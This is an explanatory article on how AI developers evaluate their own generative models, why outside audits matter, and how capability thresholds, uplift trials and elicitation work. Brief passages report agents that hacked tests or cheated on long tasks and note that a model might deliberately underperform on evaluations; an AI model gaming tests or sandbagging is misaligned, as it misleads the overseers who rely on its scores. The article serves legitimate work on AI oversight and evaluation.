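# Internal evaluation of generative AI models, and when it can stand in for an outside audit

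## Internal evaluation, outside audit, and the argument for using one in place of the other

Internal evaluation is the testing and analysis of a generative AI model by the company that develops or deploys it. A generative AI model learns patterns from large amounts of text, images, code or other data and then produces new material of the same kind on request. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The companies that make these models test them before release and usually continue afterwards. Staff measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice break into a computer network. They observe how it tends to behave, including whether it deceives the people who use it. They also attack its safeguards, which are the refusals and filters that should stop harmful use.

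In an audit, a qualified and independent party systematically checks an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria. Financial reporting, aviation and food production all have some form of audit. For generative AI, the criteria, the rules on what an auditor may see and the qualifications an auditor needs are still being developed, and trade associations have argued that internal evaluation should take the place of outside audits in the meantime.

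### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk that draws on a review of hundreds of assessment efforts, Bogen says that "red teaming", "auditing" and "evaluation" are sometimes used as synonyms and sometimes to mean "a dramatically different set of activities". A legislature therefore risks asking for one and getting another.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer definitions of evaluation, verification, assessment and audit. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms that a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Assessment means either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically through an organisation's activities, records, technologies and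 claims to give assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. Suppose a developer states that its misuse filter stops 98 of every 100 attempts to extract instructions for making a pathogen. A tester who writes new attempts and counts how many get through is evaluating the filter, while one who checks the developer's logs to see whether the original run really gave 98 is verifying the claim. An auditor would want both the logs and the new attempts, and would also want to know who chose the original 100, whether customers get the same filter, and what the company had promised to do if the figure came out at 80.

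Under that general definition, an auditor must be qualified but could be an employee. The narrower term in the paper's title, "frontier AI auditing", requires independence. Brundage and colleagues define it as third-party work on the most capable systems (those no more than a year behind the state of the art) that depends on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Companies do have internal audit teams, which Bogen places in the middle of a scale of independence, but the dispute is over whether internal evaluation can replace an outside audit.

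### First, second and third parties

*Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), includes the usual labels for who does an audit. NTIA, which ran a public consultation on AI accountability, quotes three advocacy groups that use "first-party" for internal audits and "second-party" for audits by contracted vendors. A third-party auditor is neither internal nor a contracted vendor.

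A company's own staff are a first party when they test a model before release. An external auditor hired by the company is a second party, which the advocacy groups class as a contracted vendor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire such an auditor by 31 December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with £66 million in annual funding, is a third party when it tests a developer's model before launch.

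Usage of "third party" varies, though. Brundage and colleagues apply it to evaluators who work under contract with the developer. In the certification industry, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2025) likewise classes bodies that certify AI management systems as third parties, although their clients normally pay them. Readers of an outside evaluation therefore learn little from the label and do better to ask who paid for the evaluation and who could stop its publication.

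Bogen points out that outsiders with no relationship to a company can speak freely but often lack the technical access to check whether their data is accurate. Staff who probe a model before release have little independence, but they can look for a very wide range of problems and have time to fix what they find. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against one specific measure of bias. This makes the tools easy to compare, but the audits are of little use for finding a form of discrimination that nobody had thought to measure.

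### What an audit needs, and how much of it exists

An audit needs criteria to check against, access to evidence that the public cannot see, competent and independent auditors, and a report that readers can compare with others. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of frontier AI as it stood in December 2025 along seven dimensions: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale and independence. They concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, "does not yet exist".

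Criteria are the weakest part of AI auditing. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules, but in December 2025 an AI evaluator had few comparable standards. Organisations defined "dangerous capability" differently, and the conditions for passing a test were often unstated. Developers' own promises were not much more useful as criteria. Brundage and colleagues explain that most outside work took measurements but verified few claims, partly because companies' claims about their safeguards were too vague to verify.

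Standards bodies have published a good deal related to that gap, some of it shortly before the survey, and the most complete part covers how a company organises itself. In July 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. An AI company can therefore be certified by a body that has written rules to follow. The certificate covers the company's management system, so a company could hold one even if no outsider had tested whether its newest model can write working attack code.

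The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing of the AI systems themselves. ISO (2025) published Part 2, which adapts existing software-testing standards to AI, in November 2025. Part 3, on verification and validation, has reached a final draft, which ISO (2026) sells in that form. The two parts closest to AI companies' daily work are less advanced. Part 7 is to cover red teaming, meaning structured attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail, and Part 8 systems that answer text prompts with text. Both were under development in January, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), an overview by the certification company SGS. Singapore put Part 8 forward at an international plenary in April, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), and ISO has listed it as an approved work item with a working group draft. The justification for Part 8 on the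 website of the British standards body BSI lists two existing standards on testing and evaluating AI systems.

American guidance is voluntary and mostly in draft. In AI 800-2, its draft practices for automated benchmark tests, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". A companion document, AI 800-3, sets out a statistical method for estimating the uncertainty of benchmark scores, using data from 22 large language models. NIST also plans to give standards bodies a ready-made text on testing, and had produced an outline when it last described the plan. In August 2026 it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for designing an assessment. It asked for comments by 6 October, including on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

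In Europe the standards carry legal weight. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are writing texts that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished standard and, if satisfied, has it cited in the Official Journal, after which a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. To speed up the process, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted "an exceptional and temporary measure" that lets a draft skip its formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. One major result so far is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 for its adoption and 14 October for its entry into force. CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), a catalogue entry from around the time of the June vote, still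 listed it as "Not Harmonized", so following it did not yet give a company the presumption of conformity. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 in preparation. Those still in preparation include the standards on risk management and trustworthiness, which come closest to an auditor's questions about a model.

Much more guidance now exists on how to run a test than on which results should cause concern. In July 2026, NAAIMES, the network of government testing institutes, issued a best-practice document that leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, the building of new evaluations and the interpretation of results (NAAIMES, 2026). Judging by their stated scopes, none of these guidance documents sets a level at which a model fails.

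In December 2025, outside evaluators had limited access to models, and developers decided how much to give. Most had black-box access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained the model. Early access seldom began more than a few weeks before launch. Providers also sometimes substituted weaker versions of a model without notice when their servers were overloaded, or updated the model partway through an evaluation, which invalidated the results already collected.

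There are few auditors. The same survey put the whole specialised workforce at perhaps a few hundred people, with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, two of the best-known private evaluators, and more than 100 technical staff at the UK institute. The work requires no licence, and Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds that the White House accord of September 2026, the source of the six companies' pledges, also does not define who may carry out an independent assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord's dates support the complaint. Stan lists 31 December for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for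 the controls, so companies are due to hire an auditor a month before they are due to have standards to audit against. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits.

Independence is hard to secure even where auditors are plentiful. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting to it, and audited work it had helped to design. AI evaluators depend on developers in a different way, because developers decide who gets early access to each new model. Brundage and colleagues worry that this puts subtle pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that could lead developers to withdraw access.

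The last requirement is a report that outsiders can read and compare with others. Developers publish system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards at release, but in 2025 these sometimes mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms or did not name them. Confidential contracts, each negotiated separately, governed what an evaluator could publish. A standard audit report would give the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for the last of these. The report would also need an expiry date, because companies keep changing their products after an assessment. Outside assessments so far have mostly covered the model alone, and companies have seldom opened up their governance or safety culture to scrutiny.

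Some outside reviews come close to an audit. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two Claude models, along with evaluation results, deployment information and descriptions of the safeguards. In another analysis, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. METR had no international standard to apply in the sabotage review, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first audits at the lowest level of their scale.

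### The case for letting companies assess themselves

Some commenters in an NTIA consultation, whose results the agency published in March 2024, argued for self-assessment in place of outside audits. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) collects the objections to compulsory audits. HRPA, a human-resources body, opposed any audit requirement for hiring tools "at this time" because "[m]ature, auditable, and accepted standards" for bias and fairness did not exist. It added that audits might be burdensome, deepen mistrust and violate intellectual property rights. TechNet, a technology trade association, said it was premature to mandate independent audits. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted government to let industry assess itself and to impose no uniform requirement for third-party assessment. The Developers Alliance said that accountability measures should be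 voluntary and "risk should be self-assessed". The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, replied that this is modest compared with the cost of developing the system.

Together, the comments form an argument that self-assessment should be enough without a compulsory audit. An audit compares practice with a standard, and AI has no mature standards, so a compulsory audit would be expensive and establish little. Companies also know their own systems and already have working methods for assessing them.

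NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) accepts several steps in the argument for replacing outside audit with internal evaluation. It agrees that internal evaluations are "more mature and robust currently than independent evaluations", that they benefit from access to the relevant material, and that this makes them appropriate for many companies. It also accepts a point pressed by BSA, a software trade association, that forcing companies to make their self-examinations public could make them less thorough. But it rejects the conclusion, finding self-assessments "unlikely to be sufficient" because companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and because independent evaluation has proved necessary in other fields as a check on management. NTIA asked for a mix of internal and independent evaluation, and for regulatory requirements "where warranted".

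According to NTIA, an audit can still weigh several factors without consensus standards, provided the auditor discloses its scope and method. The agency also describes audits that check whether a system's processes, controls and performance are as the company claims. In these, the auditor takes its criteria from the company's own statements, as METR largely did with Anthropic. HRPA's objection is strong against an audit that certifies a model as safe or fair by some general measure, but much weaker against one that checks whether a developer did what it said it did. An audit of claims does need claims specific enough to be false, which the developer can write.

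The lack of standards is also a problem for self-assessment. If an auditor has no accepted measure of dangerous capability, neither does the company's own team, which must then design the test, set the passing threshold and judge the results itself. The commenters' argument applies to the whole field, so it gives no reason to trust either internal evaluators or outside auditors more than the other.

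### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument that internal evaluation can substitute for an outside audit may mean that internal evaluation is the best evidence available now or, more strongly, that it makes outside scrutiny unnecessary. TechNet's position relies only on the weaker claim, since the word "premature" implies that the time for audits will come. The Developers Alliance's sentence has no such time limit.

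The weak claim is mostly right. Internal teams have access to the model's inner workings, the training records and the versions with the safeguards removed, and they can work for months, while outsiders typically get days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for audits, judge that outside assessments involve a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams. But customers and regulators see only the evidence the company chooses to publish. In the NTIA consultation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a useful condition for internal evaluation, which it considers necessary where a company cannot easily or securely give outsiders access. The company must then state publicly which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how it tests, and what it would do if it found them.

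The strong claim also requires that a developer can find whatever an outsider would find, and that it will act on those findings as an outsider would wish. There is direct evidence against the first requirement. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, so internal testing had either missed those problems or left them unfixed. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot identify every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in settings that nobody considered during development.

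The second point has less evidence from AI companies and relies more on other industries. The developer that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under rules that let the manufacturer certify much of its own work. A defender of the strong claim can cite BSA's point that people examine themselves more honestly in private. That is a fair reason to keep internal reports confidential but not to exclude auditors, since auditors in finance routinely read confidential material and publish only their conclusions.

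## Setting risk thresholds and measuring what the model can do

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop. Each company writes its own because no standard sets one. The order of the work matters because a team that tests the model before choosing a threshold will be tempted to set it just above the model's score.

### From a feared harm to a cutoff

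Evaluators start by specifying a harm and who would cause it, because "biological risk" is too broad to test. A student with some laboratory training who wants to grow a known pathogen needs different help from a state laboratory designing a new one. A model could help the student a great deal while giving the state laboratory no new information.

The company should also say how much risk of that harm it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and looked for a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability. Some companies state the severity. xAI names more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI names thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No company gave the probability it would accept, so a reader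 cannot tell whether a one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster would stop a release, or whether the chance would have to be as high as one in a hundred.

The developer next identifies the ability that would make the harm possible, and then something measurable that indicates that ability. In Meta's framework, the harm is an attack, automated from start to finish, that takes over a well-defended corporate network, and the ability is running such an operation without human help. The indicator is reliable success, at a professional's level, on complex "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. However, practice systems seldom have a security team watching for intruders, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI agents as markedly weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at work where progress is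 easy to verify. A model could therefore do very well on the challenges and still fail against a defended network.

The cutoff determines when the company must act on the indicator. The company must define "reliably" and "professional" by specifying how many tasks, how many attempts, and which professionals. It must also commit to what it will do when the model reaches the cutoff. Stelling and colleagues describe this as a pair of thresholds, in which the safeguards must reach a stated strength once the model reaches a stated ability, and the company pauses if they cannot. A complete rule might read as follows. If the model solves 24 of these 40 intrusion tasks, with ten attempts at each, the company will release it only behind a filter that stops 99 of every 100 new attempts at misuse. The company will start work on the filter when the model solves 18 tasks, because the testers may have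 missed some of the model's ability. If the test gives no clear answer, the company will act as if the model had solved 24.

The rule also needs a testing schedule, because a model's abilities can grow between tests. Naver, the South Korean internet company, promises to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies made almost no commitments about how often they would test.

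### Anthropic's thresholds in use

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 when it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, applies both thresholds to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

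Anthropic's safeguards follow from this judgement. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but filters block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The harm, the people who would cause it, the ability and the response are all fairly clear, but the cutoff is much less clear because the CB-1 definition does not specify how much help counts as meaningful.

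Anthropic worries that AI which does AI research could speed up its own development faster than anyone can respond, and has set its threshold for automated AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives a second way to reach the threshold, which is a model that could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. It also notes that the field does not advance twice as fast when staff get four times as much work done, because extra work brings diminishing returns. Measuring only output per employee therefore would not show whether the pace of progress had doubled.

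One indicator for this threshold is CoBench, in which the model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved in their work. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary on the company's August 2026 report, gives 85% as the score that Anthropic thinks would indicate a full substitute for its researchers. "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release, scored 62.8%. The company also lists what it plans to finish by the time a model reaches the threshold, including ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble.

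However, CoBench scores do not always rise with general ability. Mythos 5, which Anthropic in June called the most capable model it had trained, scored 50.3%, below the earlier Mythos Preview's 54.8%. Model 2 was well ahead of both on CoBench but only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general capability index, a lead Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Model 2 would therefore look like a larger advance under a threshold based on CoBench alone than under one based on the index alone.

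The initial choice of harms also leaves a gap. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the policy has no threshold for offensive hacking. Yet Anthropic had held Mythos 5 back from general release because of the model's hacking ability until safeguards were ready. The company acted cautiously, but outsiders had no rule written in advance from which to predict what it would do.

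### How well companies define their thresholds

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On risk tolerance and thresholds, the median was 17%, and even a company that copied the best provision from each rival would have scored only 39%.

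Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying what would count as meaningful. OpenAI had one of the few measurable thresholds, which a model meets if it delivers a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10% for the other half of the rule, a measurable standard that its misuse safeguards must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

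These scores rate companies' documents, not their conduct, so a company that ignored its own detailed policy would score well, while one with careful internal rules but a vague public policy would score badly. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. SaferAI, where the scorers worked, helped with one of the 12 frameworks, G42's, and the team scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. These caveats don't help an outsider who has to rely on the documents.

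Companies can also remove thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, left them out. Stelling and colleagues note that the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

### What each kind of test supports

Companies mostly measure a model's abilities with automated task suites. A program gives the model hundreds of problems and checks the answers, so a team can easily repeat the test on every new version. The results are good evidence that one version is better than another at problems of that type. For example, Anthropic said in September that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests it reported. Such results don't establish what a criminal could achieve with the model, and a program can grade only work that has a checkable answer.

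A plan for a weapons programme has no single correct answer to grade against, so companies ask specialists to question the model and grade what it produces. Expert grading can cover long, open-ended work and catch an error that would ruin an otherwise plausible plan. But it is slow and depends on a few people, who may disagree. An expert may also overlook a gap that would stop a beginner. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined expert questioning in biology with automated tests and two trials of whether the model helped people.

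A model's score means little without a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks. The baseline depends on who the people were, how long they had and which tools they could use. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had expert baselines for four sets of biology problems, and novices who used AI models beat the experts on three. The experts had only the internet, so the result shows that a novice with a model can outdo an expert without one, but not how an expert would do with a model.

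Time-horizon estimates put many tasks on one scale. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of eight hours does not mean that the model runs for eight hours, or that it can do everything a person does in a day. Evaluators can use time horizons to track trends, such as how fast the length of manageable tasks is growing. The estimate is reliable only if the suite includes many tasks that the model fails. Otherwise it depends heavily on the shape chosen for the curve, and METR has published a note on how modelling assumptions affect its results.

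Scores on long tasks can also be misleading. METR reports that agents can now complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but it also found that in several apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the test or otherwise cheated. Someone therefore has to check how the model succeeded before counting the score.

Most misuse thresholds concern what a person and a model can do together, which a randomised trial tests directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results. The difference is called uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines, for safety research, as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI.

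### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them received four hours of training in using AI models. The team then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

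Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

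Four of the 77 people with AI models managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, and that difference narrowly missed significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

The trial was too small to show that the models gave no useful help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded than they expected. As a result, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it. When the team pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, it estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial therefore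 gives fairly good evidence against an enormous effect but does not rule out a modest one. A company that set its threshold at "meaningful uplift" could cite the trial to argue either that its model had crossed the threshold or that it had not.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result. In their trial, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The two results are compatible because models are better at supplying information than at teaching someone to handle cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Which result matters more depends on whether the threshold concerns planning a weapon, which requires evidence like Zhang's, or making one, which requires a laboratory trial.

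*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates other trials, whose results differ just as much. A 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3. A later trial reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. The results of a laboratory pilot with five people in each group favoured AI, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

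Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while participants were still taking part. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could do. A company that must decide about a new model within weeks will usually have to rely on trials of older ones.

### Elicitation and repeated attempts

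Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A low score may reflect a weak model or weak testing, and the score alone does not show which. The simplest mistake is to test a model that refuses to answer questions about, for example, pathogens, because the score then reflects its refusals rather than its knowledge. Companies therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which are built without the safeguards.

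People can be poor at elicitation too. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture is an obvious thing to ask about. Participants who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture, so using a model more may not help unless the user also becomes more skilled. A determined attacker with months to practise might do better than either group.

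Testing should measure what a realistic attacker could do with the model, including with tools that appear after release. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on this standard and gave OpenAI 90% for describing several methods in detail. Five companies gave no indication that their testing would match an attacker's efforts.

Repeated attempts are the cheapest form of elicitation, and their effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of attempts. It fails 95% of the time, and the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.08. The chance of at least one success is the rest:

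1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 ≈ 0.92

A team that tries each task once would report 5%. An attacker who leaves a script running would succeed about 92% of the time.

The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same 5% chance of success whatever happened in the others, and often they are not. Suppose the 5% is an average over 20 tasks, and the model always solves one of them and never solves the rest. Fifty attempts at each task would leave the score at 5%. If the model instead solves half the tasks one time in ten and the other half never, 50 attempts bring the score to about 50%. A model that has a fact about a chemical wrong will probably repeat the error on every attempt. Dependence can also favour the attacker, who may read an error message and ask a better question next time.

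Testers should therefore run all 50 attempts rather than estimate the result from one. A useful report gives the share of tasks solved within one, ten and 50 attempts, and shows whether the successes cluster in a few tasks. It should also cover whether the attacker could tell a success from a failure. A computer can check in seconds whether attack code works, but to find the one correct laboratory protocol among 50, somebody has to carry them out. A company can also reduce the number of attempts by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests, but testers should report the effect of this safeguard separately from the model's ability.

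### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

If a model breaks into a test system once, it has shown that it can, even if it fails on every later attempt, as long as testers confirm that it did not cheat and had not seen the answer in its training data. A single success does not show that the model is reliable or that it would succeed against a real target.

Failure is much weaker evidence. To get from "the model failed our tests" to "the model cannot do this", a company has to assume that:

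- its testers were at least as good at elicitation as the attackers will be;
- the test was no harder than the real task, and any route an attacker might take would need the ability it measures;
- the testers made enough attempts;
- the model was not deliberately underperforming;
- nobody will later add tools or training that change the result.

A careful report states these assumptions and gives evidence for each. Too few attempts can by themselves invalidate the conclusion. Fifty failures in fifty attempts at a task are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

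Companies sometimes avoid a full set of tests by comparing a new model with a stronger one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 notes that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. If a stronger model was below a threshold, a weaker one should be too. But any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one, and a model that is weaker in general may still be better at one dangerous task.

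### When the model passes every test

For years companies could rule out dangerous abilities with fairly easy tests, because a model that could not complete a small part of a dangerous project could hardly complete the whole. Once a model passes such a test, the company can no longer rule out the ability this way, though passing does not show that the model can complete the whole project. A test on which models score near the maximum is saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one.

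In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests were already saturated, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Claude Mythos Preview then beat the best human performance on every automated research task in the suite. Anthropic still held that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

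The biology tests were also becoming less conclusive by June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 puts the model below CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, the company published its second Risk Report. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes the report's passage on Model 2, which says that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". This made the company less confident than in earlier reports.

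One remedy is to write harder tests. Anthropic tried this with CoBench, which leaves out problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. The score of 62.8% is below the mark of 85%, so the test can still measure improvement, though a few more models could close that gap. Another remedy is to rely less on single cutoffs. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy as a move away from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall judgements of risk. This is a reasonable response to tests that no longer produce a yes-or-no answer, but it gives the company more discretion and makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company broke a rule.

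Anthropic also changed the thresholds. The one for new weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August report accepts that Anthropic's models may give attackers significant uplift but finds that they do not meet the new definition. On the wording alone, a model that gives significant uplift looks very close to the old threshold.

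There is a case for the change, since the new wording is more specific and, if expertise really is what limits the development of new weapons, names the right ability. Mowshowitz accepts it as a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to the same harm. Mowshowitz also accepts that a company may loosen a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar when a decision is pending. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues lowered one of their success criteria after the study had ended but before anyone knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have changed it to get the answer they wanted. A company that rewrites a threshold when it already has the model's scores lacks that protection, but it could at least publish the result under both wordings.

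Saturation can also make a company discount a test that the model has apparently failed. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. Both objections are fair, but they were foreseeable, and the company could have written a rule in advance for handling an inconclusive score. OpenAI acted cautiously with a model called Astra. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the model's release because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities.

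## Checking that test scores are valid

Machine-learning validation means checking that a score is accurate, that nothing has inflated it, and that it holds outside the test set. Suppose a model solves 21 of the 40 intrusion tasks in the earlier example, where a score of 24 would require the company to add a misuse filter. The company can safely omit the filter only if the score of 21 is valid. The tasks might not measure intrusion, or a small change to the instructions might have raised the score to 26.

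### What carries over from classical machine learning

Validation used to be a settled routine. A team that wanted a program to spot tumours in X-rays collected images with known diagnoses and split them at random into three parts. It trained the program on the largest part, used another to choose the settings, and kept the last unused until the final test. The program had one task and every image had a right answer, so the team could count the missed tumours and false alarms. Because the test images came from the same hospitals as the rest, the error rate was a fair estimate for new patients there, but not for patients at a hospital with a different scanner.

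Generative models fail most of those conditions. Developers train them on a large share of the public internet, so a test question may well be in the training data. The same model writes code, answers medical questions and drafts letters, so there is no single population of future cases to sample from. An open-ended answer can be right in many wordings, so the error count depends on who or what grades it.

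Holding data back still matters, particularly in elicitation. Testers will overstate a model's score if they report it on the same questions they used to tune prompts and settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the NAAIMES best-practice document, ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for free experimentation, 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30%, which nobody looks at beforehand, for a final run.

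### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. To check it, the team starts by writing a definition of what is being measured, such as "refusal of harmful requests", that is precise enough for two people to sort the same outputs the same way. The team also lists what the definition leaves out, explains why the tasks and scoring rule follow from the definition, and reads the test items to see whether they fit it.

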